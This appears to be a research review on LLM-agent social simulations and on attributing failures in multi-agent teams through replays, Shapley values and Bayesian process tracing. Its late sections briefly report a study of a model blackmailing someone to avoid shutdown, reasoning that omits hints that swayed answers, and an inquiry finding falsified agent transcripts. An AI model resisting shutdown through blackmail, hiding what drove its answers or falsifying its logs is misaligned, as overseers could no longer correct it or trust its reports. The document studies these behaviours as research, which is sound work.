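Four agents play a standard public-goods game for ten periods, and each receives 20 credits per period. Every credit an agent puts into the shared project pays 0.4 credits to each of the four, so the group receives 1.6 in total and the giver loses 0.6. Agents can then pay to punish one another by deducting credits. The outcome is how often an agent contributes anything, which was 84.8% of the time without a rule.

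Liu and colleagues ran 268 configurations, 67 for each of four models, with 26 wordings of every rule. This was enough for them to estimate how few configurations would have led to the same conclusions. They drew thousands of samples of each size from the 268 and repeated the analysis on each sample.

| Rule | Predicted change | Actual change (points) | Control power | Configurations for an even chance of support |
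|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option that leaves it the most credits | Fall | −78.6 | 2.90 | 2 (the minimum) |
| Contributes what it expects others to contribute | Rise | +12.0 | 0.59 | 8 |
| Will not meet these people again | Fall | −11.5 | 0.38 | 19 |
| Dislikes ending a period with less than others | Rise | +0.4 | 0.01 | More than 10,000 |
| Will pay to make a point | Rise | −2.7 | −0.11 | – |

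The last column gives the number of configurations, n, at which the interval just reaches zero. The interval extends about 1.65/√n standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so it just reaches zero when the control power equals 1.65/√n, or when n is (1.65/control power)<sup>2</sup>. About half of all samples of that size would support the rule.

The leading rule was the same in every sample of eight or more configurations. Agreement on the conclusion for all five rules rose much more slowly, from 51.9% with 20 configurations to 80.4% with 40, 90.3% with 61 and 94.2% with 268.

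The two results differ because finding the largest effect requires comparing the rules with each other, while deciding whether each effect is real requires comparing it with zero. With eight configurations, the money-maximising rule's effect has a standard error of about 10 points and exceeds the next largest by more than 60, so it is easy to identify as the largest. That gap doesn't help show whether the other effects differ from zero, and a rule can reliably rank fourth even when it is unclear whether it has any effect.

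Some disagreement will persist even in large studies. If a rule has no effect, its 90% interval will still lie entirely on the predicted side 5% of the time. The dislike of ending up with less is close to having no effect, and it accounts for most of the disagreement that remained at 268. Agreement with the full sample measures how stable a result is, but the full sample could itself be wrong.

The ease of identifying the top-ranked rule is also not very informative. Telling an agent to take the option that leaves it the most credits is close to telling it not to contribute, and Liu and colleagues treat the rule as a check that the game works. A study comparing only the serious candidates would need more configurations to rank them. Ceiling effects would complicate that comparison, because contributions could rise by at most 15.2 points from the baseline but fall by up to 84.8. The rise of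 12 points is therefore most of what was possible.

### Wordings that pull in opposite directions

Averaging over wordings hides large differences in the effect of the dislike of ending up with less. Half of its 26 wordings raised the frequency of contributions and half lowered it, with effects from −1.18 to +0.76 baseline standard deviations. A researcher who used only one wording could have reported a clear effect in either direction.

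Chance explains part of this split. Each wording appeared in about ten configurations on average, so the standard error of its effect is as high as 9 points. Even if a rule had no effect under any wording, its estimated effect would be positive about half the time. Rerunning the most extreme wordings would show which reversals are real. But under the money-maximising rule, every wording lowered contributions by more than two baseline standard deviations.

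The position of the rule in the profile also mattered. In all the main runs, the rule came at the end. When the researchers moved it near the beginning in 28 matched configurations, the effect of contributing what one expects from others shrank by 7.9 points from its original 12. The dislike of ending up with less had almost no effect at the end of the profile, but lowered contributions by about 10 points near the beginning. As with the wording of personas, running more configurations with the rule in one place can't reveal the effect of its position.

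The conclusion also depends on which outcome is measured. The willingness to pay to make a point slightly reduced how often agents contributed, but it raised the average contribution by 1.45 credits because agents gave more when they did contribute. The summary "punishment does not help cooperation" would reflect only how often agents contributed.

### Contributions that changed before agents had seen anyone

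The fourth world tests whether cooperation spreads from agent to agent. Sixteen agents sit at four tables and play the public-goods game for five periods without punishment. The groups change every period, and no two agents meet twice. After each period, a screen shows each agent what the others at its table contributed.

This world is modelled on *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2010), which reanalysed public-goods games where the experimenters randomly regrouped human players every period. For each extra unit that one group member contributed, a player gave 0.19 units more to their new group in the next period. Players who had never met the original contributor also gave 0.07 units more two periods later.

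Three of the five rules in the simulated version had established effects on the average contribution, which was 5.93 credits in the baseline. One was the contagion rule, which tells an agent that it tends to do what the people around it were doing. It raised the average by 1.76 credits, as predicted. Taken alone, this increase would look like evidence that generosity spread through the groups.

That cannot explain the initial rise, because the traces show all three effects in the first period, before any agent had seen a screen.

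| Rule | Effect in period 1 | Average effect in periods 2–5 | Effect over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what people around it were doing | +1.6 | +1.8 | +1.76 |
| Treats what people give as what is normal here | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.92 |
| Thinks one person easing off makes little difference | −1.2 | −2.0 | −1.80 |

The middle column can be calculated from the other two by giving the five periods equal weight. The contagion rule's effect grew by only about 0.2 credits once agents could see one another. The largest growth was in the effect of the rule about easing off, which doesn't mention copying. Each overall effect has a standard error of roughly half a credit or more, so the growth in any one row could be due to chance.

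An agent can't copy contributions it has not seen. Perhaps the models read the contagion sentence as a description of a sociable person and played someone generous. An agent might also have given more hoping that others would copy it, which would be a social motive but not contagion.

Later contagion remains possible, because an initial response to the sentence could fade while copying took its place. However, the average contribution is a poor measure of copying. If every agent gave the average of what the other three at its table had just given, the overall average would never change, because each contribution would count three times at a third of its value. The spread would shrink as high and low contributors moved towards each other. Contagion should therefore make contributions more alike, but the average should be higher only if something starts them off high. Using the average to measure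 copying is an example of a problem that *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a review of such simulations, found often: studies relied on outcome measures only loosely tied to the mechanism.

Researchers could use the existing logs for a better analysis by relating each agent's contribution to what it saw in the previous period, as Fowler and Christakis did, and testing whether the contagion rule strengthens the link. They would need to compare agents within the same run and period to avoid the problem of shared circumstances that affected Vaid's networks. Baseline contributions varied widely between configurations (a standard deviation of 4.05 credits).

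Controlling what agents see would be more convincing. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) did this with people by adding computer players that always contributed everything or nothing. People gave more beside the generous players and less beside the selfish ones. But when only part of the network contained generous players, people two steps away from them gave no more than usual, so the influence did not cascade beyond immediate neighbours.

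The simulated version could have four conditions, combining the presence or absence of the contagion rule with a screen that reports either high or low contributions chosen by the researchers. If agents copy what they see, their contributions in the next period would differ between the two screens. If the rule works through copying, that difference should be larger when the rule is present. First-period contributions should not depend on the screen, so comparing them across the two screens provides a check on the experiment.

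### Checks on action, exposure and timing

The same reasoning applies to any claim that a rule works through interaction. Researchers can use the logs to check whether agents took the proposed action and whether the supposed influence reached them before the outcome changed.

Checking whether agents took the expected action often separates a mechanism that failed from one that never operated. In the discussion world, four agents talk until they agree, and the outcome is how much more extreme their opinions become. Telling them that they would rather say what they think than settle in the middle raised the number of speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2 per run, but produced no established shift in opinion. In the public-goods game, the rule about paying to make a point raised punishment from 6.7 to 22.3 acts per run without making contributions more frequent. In contrast, under the residential rule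 about meeting neighbours, agents did not take the expected action.

These counts are informative because each has a baseline. Researchers should not use them to drop runs in which the action did not occur, because the rule affects whether it occurs.

Exposure also needs to be controlled when two treatments would otherwise deliver different amounts of influence. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, asked whether four accounts pushing an argument on a simulated social platform persuade agents better than one account does. Four accounts would normally also post more, so the researchers showed each of 12 agents exactly one post pushing the argument per round for five rounds in both conditions. They confirmed from the logs that this produced 60 views per run.

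When exposure was equal, the four accounts had no reliable advantage. On a stance scale from −3 to +3, the difference was +0.057 for four smaller models (95% interval −0.009 to 0.125) and −0.040 for three larger ones (−0.113 to 0.035). The four accounts worded their posts independently, so the comparison changes the variety of messages as well as the number of sources. Usman and Williamson used the 112 matched sets of runs as the unit of analysis, rather than the 35,616 posts.

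How to interpret an early effect depends on when the treatment could begin to act. Suri and Watts reexamined an experiment by Cassar that had found different levels of cooperation on different networks. Most of the difference was present in the opening rounds, before the shape of the network could have mattered, and groups that cooperate more at the start tend to keep doing so. Adding up contributions over 80 rounds had made chance differences at the start look like an effect of the network. In the simulated cascade, the sentence stating the rule was in the profile from the beginning, so a first-period difference can be a real effect of that sentence, but not of seeing other players.

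Researchers can also use logs to find possible mechanisms that nobody has proposed. In *CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), software searches simulation records for variables that predict an outcome, then runs paired interventions on those whose causal direction is unclear. It accepts a link only if the effect is consistent across configurations.

A proposed mechanism can pass all three checks and still be wrong. Agents might take the proposed action and others might see it, but the outcome might then change for another reason. Blocking the proposed step, as with the screens, or replaying a run with that step changed gives stronger evidence.

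### What can produce a pattern and what does produce it

On the residential block, white households left more often than Black ones, by 2.4 points per period, even in the baseline, which had no added rule. The experiment shows that four different sentences can widen this gap, but not whether any of the four attitudes caused it in the baseline.

Users of older agent-based models, in which programmers write each agent's decision rules by hand, have long faced this problem. *ABM fundamentalism* (2016) quotes the modeller Joshua Epstein, who held that a model must be able to generate a social pattern to explain it, but that generating it is not enough. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) distinguishes accounts of how something could happen from accounts of how it actually happens. It borrows an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who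 pointed out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, although most people don't multiply that way.

The narrowing rules have the same limitation. Giving households a wish for a mixed area cut the gap to 0.7 points, but that doesn't mean the lack of that wish caused the gap, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. A failed rule doesn't eliminate a mechanism either, because the rule's sentence may not have produced the behaviour it names, as happened with contact between neighbours.

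Claims about people need further evidence. Zhao and colleagues grade simulations by whether they define a target pattern, propose which parts of the simulation correspond to real causes, and offer evidence that could disprove this proposal. RePair provides such evidence only about the simulated households. Its public-goods baseline already differs from human behaviour. In the original experiment, people who could punish one another kept contributing, whereas the agents' rate of contributing fell from 88.6% in the first three periods to 79.2% in the last three. The agents also directed 52% of their punishments at agents that had contributed at least their group's average.

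Finding the cause of the gap among the simulated households would require removing details from the baseline instead of adding to it. One version could hide the neighbours' racial labels, another could hide recent departures, and a third could move the block to an invented country with invented groups. If hiding departures closed the gap, households were probably reacting to one another's moves. If the gap vanished only in the invented country, the models were probably drawing on what they had learned about American history. If the gap remained when the racial labels were hidden, a preference about neighbours' race could not be sustaining it, even though adding a sentence that states such a preference can more than double it.

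## Finding which agent caused a team's failure

When a team of agents fails, the developer usually has one log and wants to know what to fix. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. It concerns a single run, whereas the matched runs in RePair are used to estimate a rule's average effect. Checking the order of events and what each agent had seen can rule out some agents, but often leaves several that could be responsible.

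### Labels from reading the log

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, the first dataset for this task, in 2025. It has 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from teams assembled by software and 58 from teams built by hand. Experts read each log and recorded the responsible agent, their reasons, and the decisive step, defined as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Nobody reran the teams to check, so the labels are the experts' judgements about what would have happened.

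The best of the original methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time. The methods were much worse at finding the step that caused the failure, with accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on the two kinds of team, as Naagarajan and Streif (2026) note in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Newer models do better at this. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the logs of the automatically assembled teams. The best of them, GPT-5.5, found the labelled step 45.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% for guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated attempts. With only 126 logs, each score is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so these results don't show that the two later models are better than GPT-5.5.

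Some of the remaining errors occur because the logs record what the agents wrote but not what they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 220 failures that include both the agents' inputs and outputs. Their best method for reading a log found the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33%.

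The labels are also open to dispute. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled every step of 289 logs, and they disagreed about which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another might accept a team that starts by writing code. A model can therefore lose points for a reasonable answer.

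A method for finding the step that caused a failure can score well without analysing the failure. On the customer-service failures that Naagarajan and Streif studied, a rule that always names the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task. No step had made failure unavoidable, so by convention the point where the agent stopped was labelled as the cause. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

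### Replaying a step with and without a correction

The definition of a decisive step suggests an experiment: restart the run at that step, correct it, and see whether the team now succeeds. Because agents behave differently each time, the definition has to use probabilities. If a<sub>t</sub> is what the agent did at step t and a′ is the correction, the effect of correcting the step is

P(success | restart at t with a′) − P(success | restart at t with a<sub>t</sub>).

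The second term isn't zero just because the original run failed, since the team might recover on another attempt.

Suppose a researcher agent, a writer and a checker produce a report on a town. The researcher gives the wrong population, the writer uses it, the checker approves the report, and the run fails. The developer replays the run from the researcher's message twenty times, ten with the message unchanged and ten with the population corrected. Four of the unchanged replays succeed because the checker notices the error. Seven of the corrected replays succeed, and other things go wrong in the remaining three.

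If the developer had run only one corrected replay, its success would have been weak evidence that the correction helped, since the team succeeds 40% of the time without it. Adding one unchanged replay would not have helped much. Even if the correction raises the true success rate from 40% to 70%, the corrected replay will succeed and the unchanged one fail only 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6).

Ten replays of each kind are still too few. The estimated effect is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of

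√(0.4 × 0.6/10 + 0.7 × 0.3/10) = 0.21,

or 21 points. The 95% interval runs from −12 to 72 points. If the correction made no difference, shuffling the labels of the twenty replays would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time.

| Replays of each kind | 95% interval if the success rates stay at 40% and 70% |
|---|---|
| 10 | −12 to 72 points |
| 20 | 1 to 59 points |
| 42 | 10 to 50 points |
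| 173 | 20 to 40 points |

Twenty of each would be just enough to detect the effect if the observed rates held exactly, but random variation would make it undetectable about half the time. About 42 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

Even a precise estimate would leave doubt about what caused the failure in the original run. The team fails 60% of the time with the wrong figure and 30% of the time with the right one. If correcting the figure never causes a failure, the formula from Goyal and colleagues gives a probability of 1 − 0.3/0.6, or 50%, that the wrong figure was necessary for this failure.

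Searching a long log makes chance findings more likely. In a run of 44 steps with no decisive step, testing every step at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms. Running 42 replays of each kind at every step would also take 3,696 replays in total. Having a model pick a few suspect steps and replaying only those needs fewer replays. The developer should then confirm the strongest suspect with fresh replays, because the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

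The unchanged replays must start from the same step as the corrected ones. Comparing the corrected replays with the original run instead can be misleading, as Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay*. Suppose the researcher opens with a greeting. Regenerating the greeting also regenerates everything after it, so the researcher may find the right population this time, making the greeting look like a cause of the failure. Shah's solution is to blame the latest step at which a new attempt still clearly changes the outcome. Unchanged replays from the same step address the problem more directly, because both sides of the comparison then regenerate everything after the greeting.

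### Studies with repeated replays

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this design with single agents that handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. Thirteen models read 62 failed runs. For each run, a model chose one step and wrote a replacement for the agent's action. The software then continued the run five times with the replacement and five times with the original action.

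The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), although the differences between the thirteen models could all be due to chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked fourth on the success of its corrections alone but ninth after subtracting the success rate of unchanged replays, because it tended to choose steps from which the agent often recovered anyway. Ranking the models by agreement with a label gave a different order again. GPT-6 Astra was the most likely to pick the step that the other models favoured, but it came eighth at repairing runs.

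In one run of 44 steps, the agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but failed because of a missing or incomplete email. The models disagreed about where to step in:

| Step | Replacement | Successes with the replacement | Successes unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up one of the customer's orders | 3 of 5, or 1 of 5 for a different order | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Pay a larger refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
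| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 for seven models, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |

If the results for steps 34 and 43 are both real, the run has no single decisive step. The rule that picks the earliest step would give 34, while a developer looking for the most reliable repair would choose 43. But five replays of each kind are usually too few to settle what went wrong in a single run. The p-value is 0.048 for a result of 5 against 1, and 0.17 for 3 against 0. Five replays of each kind are enough to estimate a model's average over 62 failures.

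Canale and Soulis also kept only failures where at most one of five unchanged replays succeeded. The failure in the invented example, with 4 successes in 10, would probably not have qualified. Occasional failures like that are harder to attribute, and the benchmark provides little evidence about them.

The best evidence for teams comes from *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 536 failures from three systems that run teams of agents on web tasks. Restarting just before the labelled step, with everything earlier reproduced exactly, led to the same failure 81% of the time. Only 52% of cases failed the same way in all three replays, even at temperature 0. Some of the variation came from outside the team. In one replay, Wikipedia refused a request that it had accepted in the original run.

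Luan and colleagues then tried to repair each failure with a single intervention. Software looked for a suspicious step, such as an action that broke an instruction, and restarted the team there with advice about the problem. This repaired 20.1% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step and 6.9% for up to three complete reruns with no advice. The targeted intervention differed in both the step and the advice, so either could explain its higher repair rate.

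The study made only one attempt per failure, so it also can't show which repaired runs succeeded by luck. One complete rerun passed by giving the right percentage of snowy New Year's Eves in Chicago from general weather patterns, without finding the data the task required. *VERSE* (2026) guards against lucky successes by counting a repair only if a second replay also solves the task. If a team recovers by chance 40% of the time, the second replay cuts the rate of false repairs from 40% to 16%.

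Another approach is to create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 such failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. *AgenTracer* uses planted faults to train a model to find the responsible step. Labelling the planted error as the cause is more reliable than relying on an expert's reading, but one success doesn't show that the run would have succeeded again without the error. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

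Replays can also match one another but differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, and used a fixed program in place of a model. Five restored copies of each state behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tool failures were rare and in 20 when failures were more common. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference.

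Comparing corrected and unchanged replays from the same saved state is still fair in such a case, but both may start from a different situation than the one in which the team failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask researchers to report how often restored runs match the original. None of the replay studies they examined had done this.

### When two agents share the cause

Correcting one step at a time can give the wrong answer when two errors are involved. Suppose the researcher gives the wrong population and the writer names the wrong county, and either mistake is enough to make the report fail. The report still fails if only one is corrected, so neither mistake appears to matter. If instead the researcher's error causes a failure only because the checker misses it, correcting either agent makes the run succeed, so each appears fully responsible.

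| Case | Neither corrected | First agent corrected | Second agent corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors, each sufficient (researcher, writer) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| An error and a missed check (researcher, checker) | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The Shapley value is one way to divide the responsibility. It averages each correction's effect over every order in which a developer could make the corrections. In the second case, whichever correction comes first prevents the failure and the other adds nothing, so each agent gets half. Shah's software recovered such a split almost exactly (0.44 and 0.45, against an expected total of 0.91), though only in artificial models whose causes were known in advance.

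The Shapley value also gives each agent half in the first case, where the developer has to make both repairs. It therefore doesn't show the difference that matters most for fixing the team. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) instead lists every smallest set of messages whose correction saves the run. There is one set of two messages in the first case, and there are two sets of one message in the second. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) applies a similar idea to financial losses. Finding the sets takes many replays, since a run with 44 steps has 946 pairs to test. The method in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* needs about half as many replays as testing every combination, but someone has to supply the correct messages.

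A third pattern, preemption, looks the same as the first in replays. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes preemption as two routes to the same outcome, one of which stops the other from operating. Suppose the writer discards the researcher's wrong population figure and substitutes a wrong figure of its own. Correcting only the researcher leaves the writer's error in the report, and correcting only the writer lets the researcher's error through. The log is more informative than the replays in this case because it shows whose figure reached the report.

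Whether an agent is to blame for missing another agent's mistake depends partly on its job. If a researcher makes an error, a checker misses it, and correcting either agent would have saved the report, the rule in Who&When assigns the failure to the researcher, whose error came first. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed to do its job. *AUDITA* (2026) assigns responsibility according to each agent's duties, and in 138 of 145 incidents it assigns responsibility to both the agent that solved the problem and the one that combined the answers. These three rules can give different answers for the same log even when there is no dispute about what each correction would have done.

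Counting labels across failed runs does not show how much missed checks matter, because when a teammate catches an error, the run often succeeds and is not counted. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed team runs and found that failures to correct errors and to reach sound decisions were the most common. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that an earlier study found that failed checks were also frequent in successful runs.

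They also give an example from their own analysis of attacks on agents. About 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent through responses from online services, but the benchmark used the same route in 85% of its tasks, so the result doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to it. To show that missed checks cause failures, researchers would have to compare failed runs with successful ones, or replay runs with a better check.

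### Stated reasons as evidence

Agents often explain their actions in the log. For example, a writer agent might note, "I'll use the researcher's figure," which is useful evidence of where the number came from. But an agent's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer or include thoughts that had no effect on it. Experiments that change what an agent sees, such as how a teammate's cheating is labelled, give stronger evidence of what caused its behaviour.

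Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out influences on their answers (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Both models are now old and the questions were short, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. But the experiment shows that when a model's reasoning doesn't mention an influence, this is weak evidence that there was none.

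Researchers can find out which of the stated thoughts matter by resampling the reasoning in the same way as the steps of a run. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues tested each sentence in a model's reasoning by generating the rest of the reasoning many times, both after the original sentence and after a replacement with a different meaning, and comparing the final answers. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to have the largest effects.

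A related study, *Thought Branches* (2025), looked at scenarios in which a model blackmails someone to avoid being shut down. The model's reasoning often included sentences about preserving itself, which look like a motive. An idea can reappear later in the reasoning after the sentence that introduced it is removed, so the study kept resampling until the idea stayed out. The resampling showed that these sentences had little effect on whether the model went ahead with the blackmail.

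The same test would work on the writer's note. The developer could restart the run just before the note, generate replacement notes that don't mention the researcher, and count how often the wrong population still appears in the report. If it appears just as often, the note describes what the writer did but didn't influence it. The researcher's message might still have influenced the writer, and the developer would have to change the message itself to test that.

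### Weighing the evidence in a trace

Developers can't always replay a run, for example because the agents acted on a live website that has since changed. Political scientists have a similar difficulty when they study the causes of one particular war or revolution. In process tracing, they look for evidence of the steps that each explanation implies and ask how much likelier that evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, express this with Bayes' rule:

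odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | explanation 1) / P(evidence | explanation 2).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the report wrongly gives the town's population as 48,210. The writer may have either copied the figure from the researcher's message or ignored the message and got the figure wrong by itself. The log shows that the researcher had also written 48,210.

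If the writer copied the figure, it would reproduce it exactly, say, 90% of the time. If the writer made its own mistake, it could have produced thousands of other numbers, so the chance of producing the same one might be 3%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.03 = 30. A developer who at first thought copying was half as likely as an independent mistake (odds of 1 to 2) would now put the odds of copying at 15 to 1, or a probability of about 94%.

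The result depends heavily on the 3%. If both agents had opened the same outdated web page, the writer might have produced 48,210 by itself 60% of the time, which would reduce the ratio to 1.5 and the probability of copying to about 43%. The log should show which pages each agent opened. If the developer can rerun the writer without the researcher's message, a few dozen attempts would give a much better estimate than a guess.

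We can weigh a missing statement in the same way. Suppose the writer's reasoning never mentions the researcher. If agents mention an influence only 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, a writer that copied the figure would leave the researcher out 75% of the time, and one that made its own mistake would nearly always do so. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.75, so the odds of copying fall only from 15 to 1 to about 11 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, once we know whether the writer copied, whether it mentions the researcher is unrelated to which figure it gives.

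This calculation shows where the figure came from, but not whether the researcher's error was necessary for the failure. The writer might have found another wrong figure if the researcher had given none. The calculation also assumes that the log is authentic. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into a security incident, found that some agent transcripts contained falsified passages, so investigators should check this assumption before relying on a log.
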